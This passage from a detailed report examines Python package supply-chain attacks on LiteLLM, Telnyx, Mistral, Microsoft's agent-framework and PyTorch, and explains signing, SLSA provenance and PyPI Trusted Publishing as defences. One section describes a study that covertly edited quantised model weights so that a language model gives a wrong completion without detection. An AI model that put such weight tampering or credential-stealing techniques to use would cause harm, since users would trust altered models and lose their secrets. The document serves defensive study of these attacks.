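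For anyone checking old logs, 16:00 is a safer cutoff than either figure. LiteLLM advises users that they may be affected if, at any time up to then, they installed or upgraded the package without pinning its version. By 16:00, LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the files.

### Why the official container image was unaffected

LiteLLM also publishes an official container image, and people who ran it were not affected. The company explains that the image's build pins its dependencies in `requirements.txt` and does not rely on the compromised packages. If the file lists `example==2.1.0`, pip installs version 2.1.0 even if 2.1.1 has just been published, whereas with `example` or `example>=2.1.0` it would normally install the new version. People who already had a copy of the image were also safe from the new uploads, because an image does not fetch newer packages by itself after it is built.

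Users who built their own images could have installed the malware. Suppose a company's Dockerfile contained `pip install litellm` without a version number, and its build service rebuilt the image from scratch at 11:00 that morning. The image would have included 1.82.8 and its start-up file. PyPI quarantined the release after two hours, which stopped new downloads but could not change the company's image. Any container started from that image, even months later, would run the malware as soon as Python started. Mistral (2026), a French AI company that had its own malicious release in May, told users to check container images, package caches and private copies of registries for the same reason.

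Pinning protected the official image against a bad package on PyPI, but not against somebody pushing a bad image. The credentials for publishing images were in the same shared environment as the PyPI token, so the attacker could have stolen them too and uploaded a malicious image under LiteLLM's name. To look for earlier tampering, LiteLLM compared 20 older PyPI releases and 20 images with their Git commits and reported that all of them matched. The wheels were fairly easy to check because they contain only Python code.

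### Telnyx and Mistral

On 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM attack, the same campaign reached `telnyx`, a package that connects programs to a telephone service. `telnyx` is not a machine-learning package, but the attack shows that one compromised tool can lead to attacks on software in other fields. Datadog identifies the malicious versions as 4.87.1 and 4.87.2.

PyPI attributes both attacks to the same exposed API token and the same exploited Trivy dependency. It does not say where Telnyx kept its token or whether a developer's device was involved. The LiteLLM malware collected such credentials, so the token could have come from a computer that installed LiteLLM on 24 March, but this is a guess.

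The malicious Telnyx versions were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's. The first report arrived after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 57 minutes later. An automatic system triggered the quarantine, though the response was slower than for LiteLLM. The system gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers and quarantines packages without waiting for staff. Akamai reports that Telnyx then moved to Trusted Publishing as well.

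Mistral's case is the only one of the five in which the affected organisation says a developer's device was involved. On 12 May 2026, a malicious version (2.4.6) of `mistralai`, the Python package for using Mistral's models, appeared on PyPI. Mistral attributes it to Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads itself between systems) that came through a compromise of TanStack, a third-party software package. The company found that the worm had affected a developer device but not its wider infrastructure. Mistral does not say whether the device was a laptop, whether the company managed it, or which credential the worm took from it.

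The worm also published nine versions of Mistral's JavaScript packages on npm, but they did nothing because they tried to run a file that did not exist. The malware in the Python version worked, but only on Linux and only when a program imported the package, not when someone installed it. Someone uploaded that version between 00:00 and 01:00 UTC, and it was removed between 03:00 and 04:00, so it was available for between two and four hours.

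GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) reproduces the project's security notice. According to the notice, Mistral's normal release pipeline already used Trusted Publishing, the measure that LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted after their attacks, but the malicious 2.4.6 release bypassed it. The repository had no tag, commit or workflow run for that version.

PyPI must therefore have accepted another credential for the same project, most likely an API token that was still valid. Setting up a safer way to publish does not help much if the old way still works. A worm that searches a developer's files will find an old token whether the maintainer kept it for emergencies or forgot about it.

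### Microsoft's unexplained release

On 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, a Microsoft package for building AI agents. Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later. The exposure lasted about 45 to 55 minutes. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts its end at about 21:20, while *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis from the security company Wiz (Read, 2026), puts it at about 21:30.

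Both versions used the same Python feature as LiteLLM 1.82.8. Installing the package placed a `.pth` file in `site-packages`, which ran the malware each time Python started. The malware searched mainly for credentials to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and to the build systems connected to Azure. The second version also tried to obtain short-lived identity tokens from GitHub's hosted build service. In some configurations, these tokens can give access to a company's cloud account without a stored password. The malware could therefore steal secrets from a developer's laptop, but an automated build that installed the package might have exposed more.

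Microsoft has not explained how the attacker was able to publish. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, apologised on 25 November for taking the project's GitHub repository offline and called this a necessary precaution. Microsoft confirmed in the same statement that the two uploads were unauthorised. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that Microsoft still had no date for reopening the repository.

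Read found no tag or release for 1.26.1 in the repository and no malicious code on its main branch. Microsoft normally publishes a wheel and an sdist together, alongside a matching version of a companion package, `agent-framework-core`. The attacker uploaded only a wheel, which still depended on version 1.26.0 of the companion. Read takes this as a sign that somebody built 1.26.1 outside the normal process and uploaded it directly. That seems right, but the evidence doesn't show whose access the attacker used, or whether the upload came from a laptop, a pipeline or an administrator's account.

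KBY Technologies mentions an unconfirmed theory from The Register that the attacker got into an administrator account for Microsoft's GitHub organisation. Earlier in the year, an attacker stole the PyPI token for another Microsoft package, `durabletask`, but Read has not linked the two incidents.

It is also unclear whether anyone had started to respond before the second upload. KBY Technologies reports that 1.26.1 had already been rolled back to the clean 1.26.0 by then, which would mean the clean-up failed to cut off the attacker's access. Read describes a narrower change, in which the attacker restored one altered file to its clean form inside 1.26.2 and put the malware in a new file. A search for the malicious filenames from 1.26.1 would therefore miss 1.26.2. In either case, the attacker could still publish half an hour after the first upload.

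The damage was probably much smaller than in the LiteLLM case. Read gives the package's normal rate as about 41,000 downloads a week, and at that rate about 180 people or machines would have downloaded it in 45 minutes. The malware sent the data it collected to a free web service that stores a limited number of requests, and Read confirmed that it captured at most 50. Some of those may still contain working credentials for companies' cloud accounts.

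### PyTorch nightly in 2022: an attack without a stolen credential

An older attack on PyTorch users required no access to the project. In December 2022, PyTorch published nightly builds, which are test versions made from the latest code, through its own package server. Those builds depended on `torchtriton`, a package PyTorch hosted on the same server. An attacker registered that name on PyPI, where nobody had claimed it.

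When users installed a PyTorch nightly build, pip found two packages called `torchtriton`, one from PyTorch and one that an attacker had uploaded to PyPI. PyTorch explains that PyPI took precedence, so pip installed the attacker's version. PyTorch's own wheels were genuine. The attack affected people who installed the Linux nightly builds between 25 and 30 December, but not users of the stable versions. The malicious code ran only when a program imported `triton`, which PyTorch did not do by default. It then uploaded files from the user's home folder, including the keys they used to log in to other computers.

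PyTorch was vulnerable because it spread its packages over two registries, as GPU projects often do. It did not report any stolen password or token, or any compromised developer device. PyTorch fixed the weakness by renaming the dependency to `pytorch-triton` and registering a dummy package under the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could claim it.

### Controlling the build and controlling publication

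Good evidence indicates that the attacker bypassed the project's build process in the LiteLLM and Mistral cases, and the clues from `agent-framework` suggest the same. By contrast, in the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, the project's own pipeline built malicious releases.

Even if a project stops building releases on laptops, an attacker who steals an ordinary PyPI API token can still upload a release from any computer. The malicious file then appears on the project's official page next to the real releases, and `pip install` treats it as the newest version.

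To protect users by releasing only from its build service, a project has to remove every credential that works from anywhere else, including forgotten tokens, and protect the accounts that can create new ones. It also has to keep the publishing credential away from other jobs on the build service. As far as LiteLLM's maintainers know, its token was not on anyone's laptop, but a security scanner could still read it.

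An outsider running a script could have flagged some of these releases as suspicious within minutes of upload. Mistral's had no matching tag, and Microsoft's lacked both a tag and the usual sdist. However, pip does not check for either before installing a package. A missing tag or sdist does not prove an attack, because honest maintainers sometimes publish only a wheel or forget to create a tag.

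| Malicious package | Entry point | Credential used | Project's build process used? | Time online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `torchtriton`, December 2022 (history) | Unregistered name on PyPI | None stolen | No | Up to about 5 days |
| `litellm`, March 2026 | Compromised Trivy scanner in the pipeline | PyPI API token | No | 2 h 32 min according to PyPI; about 40 min according to LiteLLM |
| `telnyx`, March 2026 | Exploited Trivy dependency; details not stated | API token | Not stated | 3 h 42 min |
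| `mistralai`, May 2026 | Developer's device, affected by a worm | Not stated; probably an API token | No | 2 to 4 h |
| `agent-framework`, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently not | 45 to 55 min |

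## What do signatures and build provenance prove?

PyPI accepted the malicious LiteLLM wheels because they were uploaded with a valid token. Signatures and provenance records can give users more evidence, but people often confuse three claims about a file: that nobody has changed it, that a particular party signed it, and that a particular system built it from particular source code.

A digest supports the first claim, provided the user has a reliable copy of it to compare. To show who stands behind a file, a publisher can sign it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signing programs normally sign the file's digest, so a valid signature also shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. Under the definitions in SLSA, the specification for grading builds, a bare signature carries a single bit of information. The signer and the user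 have to agree separately on whether it means, for example, "I made this file" or "I tested this file".

An attestation makes the signer's claim explicit. A provenance attestation, for example, can name the source commit, build system and settings, and the signature covers the whole statement. The signature shows who made the statement, but the statement can still be wrong. The maintainer with the altered compiler could, in good faith, sign an attestation that the wheel contains only code from the tagged commit.

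### How Sigstore signs a file

Traditional signing requires developers to guard a private key for years and users to find the right public key. Sigstore, a free public signing system, instead ties each signature to an account the developer already has. Sigstore calls this keyless signing, although a key exists for a few minutes. The steps below use Cosign, Sigstore's command-line program, and come mainly from Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* and *Security model*.

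1. Cosign creates a new key pair in the computer's memory. The private key is never written to disk.
2. The developer logs in with a GitHub, Google or Microsoft account. Sigstore's login service then issues an OIDC token, a short-lived signed statement of identity that another service can check. (OIDC stands for OpenID Connect, a common standard for logging in to one service with an account from another.)
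3. Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, the part of Sigstore that issues certificates. It also signs a piece of the token with the private key, to prove that it holds that key. Fulcio checks both signatures.
4. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the public key to the identity in the token, and enters it in a public log of certificates.
5. Cosign signs the file's digest with the private key, then discards the key.
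6. Cosign sends the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which adds an entry with the time. Rekor's operators cannot change old entries without outsiders being able to detect it.

Sigstore's *Fulcio* explains that a certificate is valid for only ten minutes, so it expires long before most users install the file. Users can still verify the signature because the log entry shows that the developer signed the file while the certificate was valid. A thief who searches the laptop a week later finds no signing key to copy.

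To verify a file, the user gives Cosign the signer's expected identity, such as an email address, and the expected issuer, the service that vouched for that identity. Cosign checks that the signature matches the file, that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the time recorded in the log falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period, and that the identity and issuer match those the user gave.

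Comparing the signer with an expected identity matters most, because anyone with a Google account can obtain a valid Sigstore signature on malware. Cosign therefore requires the user to supply an identity, or a pattern for one, when verifying a keyless signature. A loose pattern, such as one that accepts any address on GitHub, would also accept a signature from an attacker's repository there. Sigstore's *OIDC Verification Cheat Sheet* advises users who don't know the right values to look in the project's README, documentation or website, although an attacker who controls the repository can edit the README.

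Sigstore also cannot distinguish an account's owner from a thief who has logged in as the owner, because Fulcio accepts a valid OIDC token as sufficient proof of identity. Any certificate the thief obtains appears in the public log, but Fulcio does not monitor the log for owners. They have to monitor it themselves or have someone else do so, and a volunteer with a small package may well do neither.

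### A signature from a person and a signature from a workflow

If the maintainer signs on a laptop, the certificate contains an email address, say `maria@example.org`. An automated workflow has no email account, so the build service issues an OIDC token for the job itself. According to Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio*, the certificate for a GitHub job identifies it by the location of the workflow file and the branch it came from, for example `https://github.com/example/gpulib/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main`. Extra fields record the commit and the event that started the job.

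The email signature shows that somebody with access to Maria's account approved the file, but not where she built it or from what. Malware on the laptop might not need to wait for her to sign, because it could use her logged-in browser session to request its own certificate.

The workflow signature shows that a job running a particular file of build commands signed the wheel. Anyone can read that file and the source commit if the repository is public. Someone with only the project's stolen PyPI token cannot obtain the certificate needed for this signature, so a wheel they uploaded would lack it. An attacker who gains control of the workflow can obtain the certificate, as happened in the Ultralytics attack.

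A workflow signature leaves out much of what happened during the job, but the project can add a provenance attestation to record more of it.

### What a provenance attestation contains

Most tools write provenance in the in-toto format, a general framework for signed statements about steps in making software. SLSA specifies which facts a provenance statement should contain. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes how Sigstore packs such a statement in three layers. The innermost is the statement, the next adds the signature, and the outermost adds the certificate or public key needed to check the signature.

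The example below is an invented statement for version 1.4 of a small GPU library, with shortened values. Real statements use a stricter notation and full web addresses.

```
subject
  name:          gpulib-1.4-cp312-cp312-manylinux_2_28_x86_64.whl
  digest:        sha256:9f2c...e1
buildDefinition
  buildType:     GitHub Actions workflow
  externalParameters
    repository:  example/gpulib
    ref:         refs/tags/v1.4
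    workflow:    .github/workflows/release.yml
  resolvedDependencies
    source:      example/gpulib, commit 7b31...c4
runDetails
  builder.id:    GitHub-hosted runner
  invocationId:  run 5120
```

The subject ties the statement to one exact file. If somebody uploads a different wheel under the same name, its digest won't match.

The external parameters are the choices made by whoever started the build. According to SLSA, users must check these values, because even a trustworthy builder will record a bad choice. Suppose an attacker copies the library to `attacker/gpulib`, adds malware and builds it on the same service. The resulting attestation is correctly signed and accurate, so a user has a reason to reject it only if they expect `example/gpulib`.

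The resolved dependencies list what the build used, including the exact commit, which, unlike the tag, cannot later move. The rest of the list may be incomplete even at SLSA's highest level. For example, it may omit a compiler or a copy of Cython that the job downloaded.

The builder's identifier names the system that ran the build and wrote the record. Under SLSA, this identifier is meant to be the only field that determines a build's level, so a service with safer and less safe modes must give each mode its own identifier. GitHub's own runners could share one identifier, while each self-hosted runner might have a separate one, since users have no reason to trust them all equally. Users should also check that the signer is entitled to sign for that builder, as GitHub is for GitHub Actions but not for Google's build service.

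SLSA makes an exception for the names and digests of the output files, which the job's own commands may supply even at the highest level. A workflow could therefore download a finished wheel from a maintainer's laptop and report it unchanged as the output. The provenance would be valid even though the hosted machine had compiled nothing. Someone reading the workflow file would probably notice the download, but a program that checked only the signature and the repository name would not.

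### The SLSA levels, and how far a workstation can get

Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, released in November 2025, is current and grades builds from Level 0 to Level 3 (SLSA, 2025). The table follows SLSA's *Build*, with a column for workstations.

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection | Possible on a workstation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Yes |
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Honest mistakes, such as building from a commit missing from the public repository | Yes |
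| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build, writes the provenance and signs it | Changes to the file after the build | No |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the build commands | Tampering during the build by other jobs, insiders or people with stolen credentials | No |

A build on a workstation can reach SLSA Level 1 because the specification counts an individual's workstation as a possible build platform. At that level, the provenance record can be incomplete and unsigned, and the specification calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". Level 2 requires every build step to run on a hosted platform and explicitly excludes workstations.

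The exclusion makes sense because a laptop, unlike a hosted service, doesn't separate the part that writes the provenance from the machine that runs the project's commands. If Maria signs her Level 1 record with Sigstore, users can see that it came from her account, but the build remains at Level 1, even if her laptop is managed.

The careful offline computer described earlier also falls short of SLSA Level 2, even though it may be safer than many builds that reach it. The levels measure how much evidence outsiders have about a build, and even an excellent private procedure produces little. SLSA does allow a hosted platform to write provenance afterward, by rebuilding the file and getting the same bytes. A project could use this to support a wheel first built on a laptop, provided the build is reproducible, which is hard to achieve for GPU code.

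Level 2 is a modest standard. According to SLSA, an attack on it "may be easy to perform", and it is likely to deter mainly people who have something to lose, such as employees. The specification recommends Level 3 for most software releases.

Self-hosted runners are harder to classify, and SLSA notes that this can be confusing. The requirements for a runner depend on which machine writes the provenance. If the runner writes it, the runner must meet all the requirements. If the hosted platform writes it and only sends individual jobs to the runner, the requirements don't apply to the runner. The specification states that Level 3 does not prohibit a build from calling on a self-hosted runner outside the platform's protection. A Level 3 release could therefore be compiled on somebody's desktop PC. Anyone relying on the level for a GPU package should find out which machines ran the compiler.

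A SLSA level also applies only to the artefact itself, not to its dependencies. A Level 3 wheel can include a library that somebody built on an unmanaged machine with no record of the build. SLSA deliberately defines levels this way because otherwise no project could reach a level until all its dependencies had reached it. An early draft had a fourth level that required pinned and fully listed dependencies, no outside material during the build, and reproducible output. Those requirements may return in a later version.

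The SLSA build levels do not assess the quality of the source code or the honesty of its authors. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a separate Source Track, which grades how a project manages changes to its code. Its second level focuses on keeping a reliable history, and its third on continuously enforcing the project's rules. Even together, the two tracks would not stop a project from deliberately publishing malware, although provenance would make it easier to find the code responsible.

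### Container images and moving tags

Cosign can sign a container image and store the signature in the same registry. *Keyless Container Image Signing with Sigstore Cosign*, a practical walkthrough, points out that pinning a digest doesn't show who pushed the image. A signature on the digest can provide that identity.

The signer has to choose the right digest, however. Suppose Maria pushes a clean image as `gpulib:1.4` at 10:00. At 10:01, an attacker with a stolen registry password pushes a malicious image under the same tag. At 10:02, Maria runs `cosign sign` on the tag. Cosign looks up the digest that the tag points to and signs it, as DigiCert's *Sign container images using cosign KMS plugin* explains, so Maria signs the attacker's image.

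If she had instead copied the digest that `docker push` printed at 10:00, Cosign would have signed the clean image and the malicious one would have no signature. The manual for Sigstore's *cosign sign* warns about this kind of tampering and tells people to sign by digest.

Users can make a similar mistake by checking the signature on `gpulib:1.4` and then pulling `gpulib:1.4`, because the tag can move between the two lookups. It is safer to look up the digest once, verify the signature on it, and pull by that digest. An attacker could also point the tag back to an old image with a known weakness, and its signature would still pass because Maria did sign it.

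A container image's signature covers everything in the image, including anything the signer doesn't know is there. A company that unknowingly built the malicious LiteLLM release into its own image could have signed the image, and every later signature check would have passed.

### Signed model files

Publishers can sign a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in much the same way. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that also hosts SLSA, has a Sigstore-based scheme called Model Signing. NVIDIA signs models in NGC, its online catalogue of AI software. Liu and Tsai explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that both sign a manifest that lists the digests of all the released files. One signature can therefore cover weights split over many files and smaller files such as the tokenizer, which converts text into the units a model processes.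 If somebody replaces any listed file, verification fails.

The manifest identifies the publisher and the files. It doesn't show which data the publisher trained on, or whether the model behaves well.

Checking large models also takes time. Gan and Ghodsi report that computing the digest of GPT2-XL, an old model with about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. If the time grows in proportion to size, a model with 70 billion parameters would take:

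26 seconds × 70 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1,140 seconds ≈ 19 minutes

Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking a model's digest every time a server loads it, because an insider could alter the files in storage. Standard digests process a file in sequence, and the delay is tolerable after a download but awkward at every load. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, splits the model into blocks, computes the digests in parallel on the GPU and combines them. It was up to 269 times faster than their CPU version.

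### The signed model and the quantised one

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files its developer signed. The copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and a volunteer or another company often makes it. Its bytes differ from the original's, so users cannot verify it with the developer's signature.

In an October 2026 paper, Liu and Tsai measured how far outsiders could check such copies by repeating the conversion. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, they examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories that offer files in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Two had no suitable file. None of the other 198 recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion, and GGUF has no field for it. The descriptions of 19 models named the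 version of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program, but not the full environment.

People can still reproduce some of the files. Liu and Tsai chose four repositories from one unusually open publisher and tried to recreate two files from each. Using only the published information, they matched one of the eight. After supplying two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact number format for each part of the model, they matched seven on x86 processors and five on ARM processors. They never found the right environment for the eighth file, which came from an older version of llama.cpp.

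The compiler setting matters because of rounding. Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. The conversion program tries many scaling factors for each small block of weights and keeps the best one. A tiny rounding difference can change which factor it keeps, and therefore which weights it stores. In one test, turning off the combined operation made the results identical on both kinds of processor for all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September, llama.cpp had not made this the default.

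Some conversions also use measurements of which weights matter most, taken by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai repeated those measurements with the same text and program version, and none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. Publishers who want others to check the conversion therefore have to release the measurements they used.

Ignoring small differences in a model's weights can let tampering through. Liu and Tsai estimate that a verifier who tolerates the differences between all the environments they tested would miss random changes to nearly 0.2% of the weights, about two million edits in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A targeted attack can need far fewer edits. By slightly changing the stored values for a single word, they got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks flagged the change. The same method failed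 on another prompt, so the attack is not dependable, but it is still a good reason to insist on an exact match.

The person who makes the quantised copy could sign it. Users would then know who made their copy, but a dishonest converter can also sign an altered model. Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of all their inputs and settings, so that others can repeat the conversion and publish whether the result matches. Even an exact match would not reveal that the original model's developer had designed it to misbehave only after quantisation.

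The study found no tampering in the popular files, but it also found that outsiders have no complete record to check them against. A wheel published from a laptop has the same problem. The study recreated seven files, but that is little evidence about other publishers, most of whom may disclose less.

### Does a secure registry make signing unnecessary?

Signatures protect users only if publishers sign their packages and users check the signatures, and both take work. Registries can now require a second proof of identity at login, control who may publish each package, keep logs and encrypt downloads, so it is reasonable to ask what a signature adds when a well-run registry has already established who uploaded a file.

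*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) concedes part of this objection. It accepts that signing can be redundant when a user downloads a file directly from a well-secured registry, but argues that many files reach users less directly. Companies often fetch packages through a proxy, which is their own server that keeps copies. Public mirrors duplicate whole registries to speed up downloads. Some secure networks have no internet connection, so staff carry files in on a drive.

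In each case the user depends on another party. A signature travels with the file, unlike the registry's login checks and logs, so the last user in the chain can still check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. This matters in machine learning, where people already install GPU wheels from project servers, release pages and volunteers' collections.

Registries also have security failures. Kalu and Davis report that attackers broke into RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, in 2013, and that its operators had to rebuild the service and verify its packages. In 2016, a bug in RubyGems could have let someone replace certain files that others had uploaded.

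Kalu and Davis's position paper doesn't measure how often mirrors or proxies deliver altered files. A company can cover part of that risk more simply by recording a package's digest from PyPI, which lets it detect a changed copy from any mirror without a signature. But it has to obtain a new digest for every version, and the digest doesn't identify the publisher. Kalu and Davis define signing broadly enough to include digests that a publisher distributes through its own secure channel, so the two sides may disagree less than they seem to.

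The attacks in the last section suggest a different reason for attestations, which also applies to direct downloads. Those attackers published through PyPI itself, so they didn't need a mirror. SLSA argues that access rules are almost impossible to set up correctly and keep correct, so it asks for each artefact to come with proof that the expected system built it. Mistral's malicious release, which bypassed Trusted Publishing, fits that argument well.

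A second signature from the developer's laptop would have added much less, because malware there might have obtained that too. The malicious LiteLLM wheels would have lacked provenance from the normal release workflow, but pip would still have installed them unless the registry or the user's own tools had refused files without it.

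## How does PyPI check where a release came from?

PyPI checks a credential before it accepts any upload, but an API token shows only that the uploader had a copy of the token. In 2023 PyPI introduced Trusted Publishing, which lets a project upload by proving which automated workflow is sending the file. In 2024, under a standard called PEP 740, it began to publish signed records of that workflow that users can check. Both are optional, and an ordinary upload from a laptop gets neither.

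### Trusted Publishing, step by step

PyPI's *Introducing trusted publishers* announced the system in April 2023, at first for GitHub Actions only. Google paid for the work, and the security company Trail of Bits did much of the development. The steps below follow PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* and use the invented library from the last section, which Maria keeps in the GitHub repository `example/gpulib`.

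1. Maria logs in to PyPI once and registers a publisher for her project. She enters the repository, the workflow file `release.yml` and, if she wants, a named GitHub environment such as `release`. PyPI also stores the permanent ID number of the account `example`.
2. When she releases version 1.4, the workflow asks GitHub for an OIDC token. GitHub signs the token, which contains claims: statements of which repository, workflow and environment the job belongs to.
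3. The workflow sends the token to PyPI. PyPI checks GitHub's signature, then compares the claims with the publishers that projects have registered.
4. If the claims match, PyPI issues an API token that expires after 15 minutes. It works only for projects that have registered this workflow.
5. The workflow uploads the files with that token, just as it would with any other.

Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) points out that an attacker who knows every claim still can't forge the OIDC token without GitHub's signing key. The stored ID number protects against someone taking over an abandoned account name. If Maria's group gave up the account name `example`, a stranger could take it, create a repository called `gpulib` and add a `release.yml`. PyPI would refuse because the ID wouldn't match, even though the names would. For projects on GitLab, another code host, PyPI compares only the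 names, and PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that this attack remains possible there.

PyPI exchanges the OIDC token for an ordinary API token instead of accepting it directly as an upload credential, so the existing upload code needed few changes. The exchange also helps with leaks. PyPI's own tokens all start with `pypi-`, so GitHub can search public repositories for them and PyPI can revoke any that GitHub finds.

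A project can register several workflows, for instance one for Linux wheels and another for macOS wheels. PyPI allows this because many packages with compiled code already published from separate workflows, but it recommends collecting all the wheels and publishing them in one step.

The claims in PyPI's example don't describe the machine that runs the job. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that npm, the JavaScript registry, requires cloud-hosted runners for its version of Trusted Publishing. PyPI appears to have no such rule. If it doesn't, a workflow can qualify for Trusted Publishing even when its self-hosted runner is somebody's desktop PC.

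### Compared with a token on a laptop

With Trusted Publishing, the laptop no longer needs a long-lived upload token that malware could copy. Larson (2026) makes this argument in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*.

An attacker who controls the workflow can still publish. PyPI tells maintainers to guard a registered workflow as carefully as an API token. It also warns that removing a maintainer from a project leaves in place any publisher that person registered, because publishers belong to projects, not people. A publisher that an intruder registered from a stolen account would also remain after that account was removed from the project.

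PyPI supports Trusted Publishing from only some build services. As of October 2026, Nesbitt lists GitHub Actions, GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState, and a trial for organisations that run their own GitLab servers. Larson's slides from June list CircleCI as "in review". LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, so the project presumably had to move at least the publishing step elsewhere when it adopted Trusted Publishing after the March attack.

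### What PEP 740 adds

With Trusted Publishing alone, only PyPI can verify where a release came from. PyPI can't show users the OIDC token because it is secret, and if PyPI listed the token's claims, users would have to trust that the list was accurate. In *PEP 740*, Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram (2024) proposed a way to attach signed attestations to each file. PyPI made the feature generally available in November 2024.

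As Trail of Bits' *Attestations* explains, the release workflow uses its GitHub identity to get a short-lived Sigstore certificate. It then signs a statement containing the file's name and digest, and uploads the statement with the file. PyPI checks the signature and checks that the identity in the certificate matches one of the project's registered publishers. It also requires proof that Sigstore's two public logs contain the matching entries.

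According to PyPI's *Introduction* to the feature, each file can have up to two attestations: a publish attestation, which states which Trusted Publisher uploaded the file, and SLSA build provenance, the fuller record described in the last section. The usual GitHub publishing tool produces only a publish attestation by default, and Nesbitt found only that type for the pip 26.2.2 wheel.

The certificate behind a publish attestation records the commit that the workflow ran from. But a wheel gets a valid publish attestation even if a maintainer compiled it on a laptop and the workflow only downloaded it and uploaded it to PyPI. Trail of Bits therefore claimed a bit too much when it told maintainers that they would get "build provenance by default".

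Users can look up attestations on the project's page or through PyPI's Integrity API, which programs can query for one file at a time. The attestation contains the commit's identifier but no copy of the code. A participant in the launch discussion, *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, asked whether the commit would stay available, and another replied that the attestation was "only a record and not an archive".

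The new system replaced PGP signatures, which PyPI stopped accepting in May 2023. PGP is an older signing system in which each developer looks after a long-lived key. When PyPI reviewed the uploaded signatures, it found many that neither PyPI nor users could verify. PyPI also prefers attestations because developers lose keys or have them stolen, and because a PGP signature doesn't link a file to a source repository.

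### The warnings PyPI now shows

Until recently, few users would have seen attestations, because PyPI displayed them on each file's details page. On 6 November 2026, PyPI (2026) announced a security tab on every project's page. A release has "full provenance" if every file has at least one attestation of either type, and "no provenance" if none has. Users can't cryptographically verify the origin of a release with no provenance, but PyPI stresses that such a release isn't necessarily malicious.

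PyPI also shows four warnings. The middle column below is based on *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the examples in the last column are invented.

| Warning | What PyPI has found | A harmless cause at gpulib |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete provenance | Only some files in the release have attestations | Maria built one wheel on her own GPU machine and uploaded it with a token |
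| Inconsistent provenance | Files in one release come from different repositories or build systems | The Windows wheels come from a separate repository |
| Change of provenance | The repository or workflow differs from an earlier version's | The group renamed its GitHub account |
| Loss of provenance | Earlier versions had attestations and this one doesn't | The hosted build failed, so Maria released from her laptop |

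The loss warning would be the most useful one against a stolen token. Mistral normally published through Trusted Publishing, but the malicious release in May bypassed it. If Mistral's earlier versions had attestations, the same upload today would put a warning at the top of the project's PyPI page. LiteLLM was already publishing with a stored token before its attack, so it would have had no provenance to lose and the warning would not have appeared. In both cases, anyone who ran `pip install` without visiting the page would have seen no warning.

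Since July 2026, PyPI has also rejected new files for any release more than 14 days old. Before that, someone with a stolen token could have added a malicious wheel to a version that people had used safely for years, and pinning the version number wouldn't have protected those users. PyPI knows of no attacker who did this (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). The rule stops GPU projects from adding a wheel for a new CUDA version to an old release, which will inconvenience some of them.

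### What a laptop upload can and cannot get

A maintainer can still upload from a laptop with an API token, and pip will install the result like any other release.

The maintainer can also make the token safer. In *New OIDC providers for Trusted Publishing*, a 2026 thread on Python's discussion forum, the PyPI administrator Donald Stufft explains that anyone who holds a PyPI token can, without contacting PyPI, make a copy limited to certain projects or a certain period. Nobody can remove the limits from that copy. Maria could keep her full token offline and upload with a copy that works only for `gpulib` and only for the next hour. That would leave much less for malware to steal, though users still wouldn't learn anything about the build.

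A laptop upload can't include either type of attestation, because PyPI accepts signatures only from Trusted Publisher identities. If Maria signs the wheel with Sigstore under her email address, PyPI won't accept the signature even if it is valid. At the 2024 launch, the developers said they would look into email identities after covering the remaining build services, but PyPI's rules still don't include email identities.

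A package's publisher can post a signature somewhere other than PyPI. OpenDev, whose communities are responsible for around a thousand packages on PyPI, posts PGP signatures on its own website. An OpenDev administrator calls this good enough for the people who use its packages, but users have to know the site exists.

### How many projects use it

| Period | Projects set up for Trusted Publishing | Files uploaded that way | Attestations |
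|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (history) | not stated | about 10% | not yet available |
| November 2024 (history) | 19,578 | not stated | 18 of the 360 most-downloaded packages |
| October 2025 | about 45,000 | over 25% | not stated |
| All of 2025 | over 50,000 by December | over 20% | 17% of uploads |

The November 2024 row comes from Trail of Bits, the monthly figures from PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations*, and the last row from the year-end review by PyPI (2025). These registry-wide figures are about a year old, and the shares may well have risen during 2026, since many projects changed how they publish after an attack.

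The growth in percentages hides something. PyPI received 241,000 files in February 2024 and 377,000 in October 2025. Taking the shares as 10% and 25%, the files that arrived without Trusted Publishing were:

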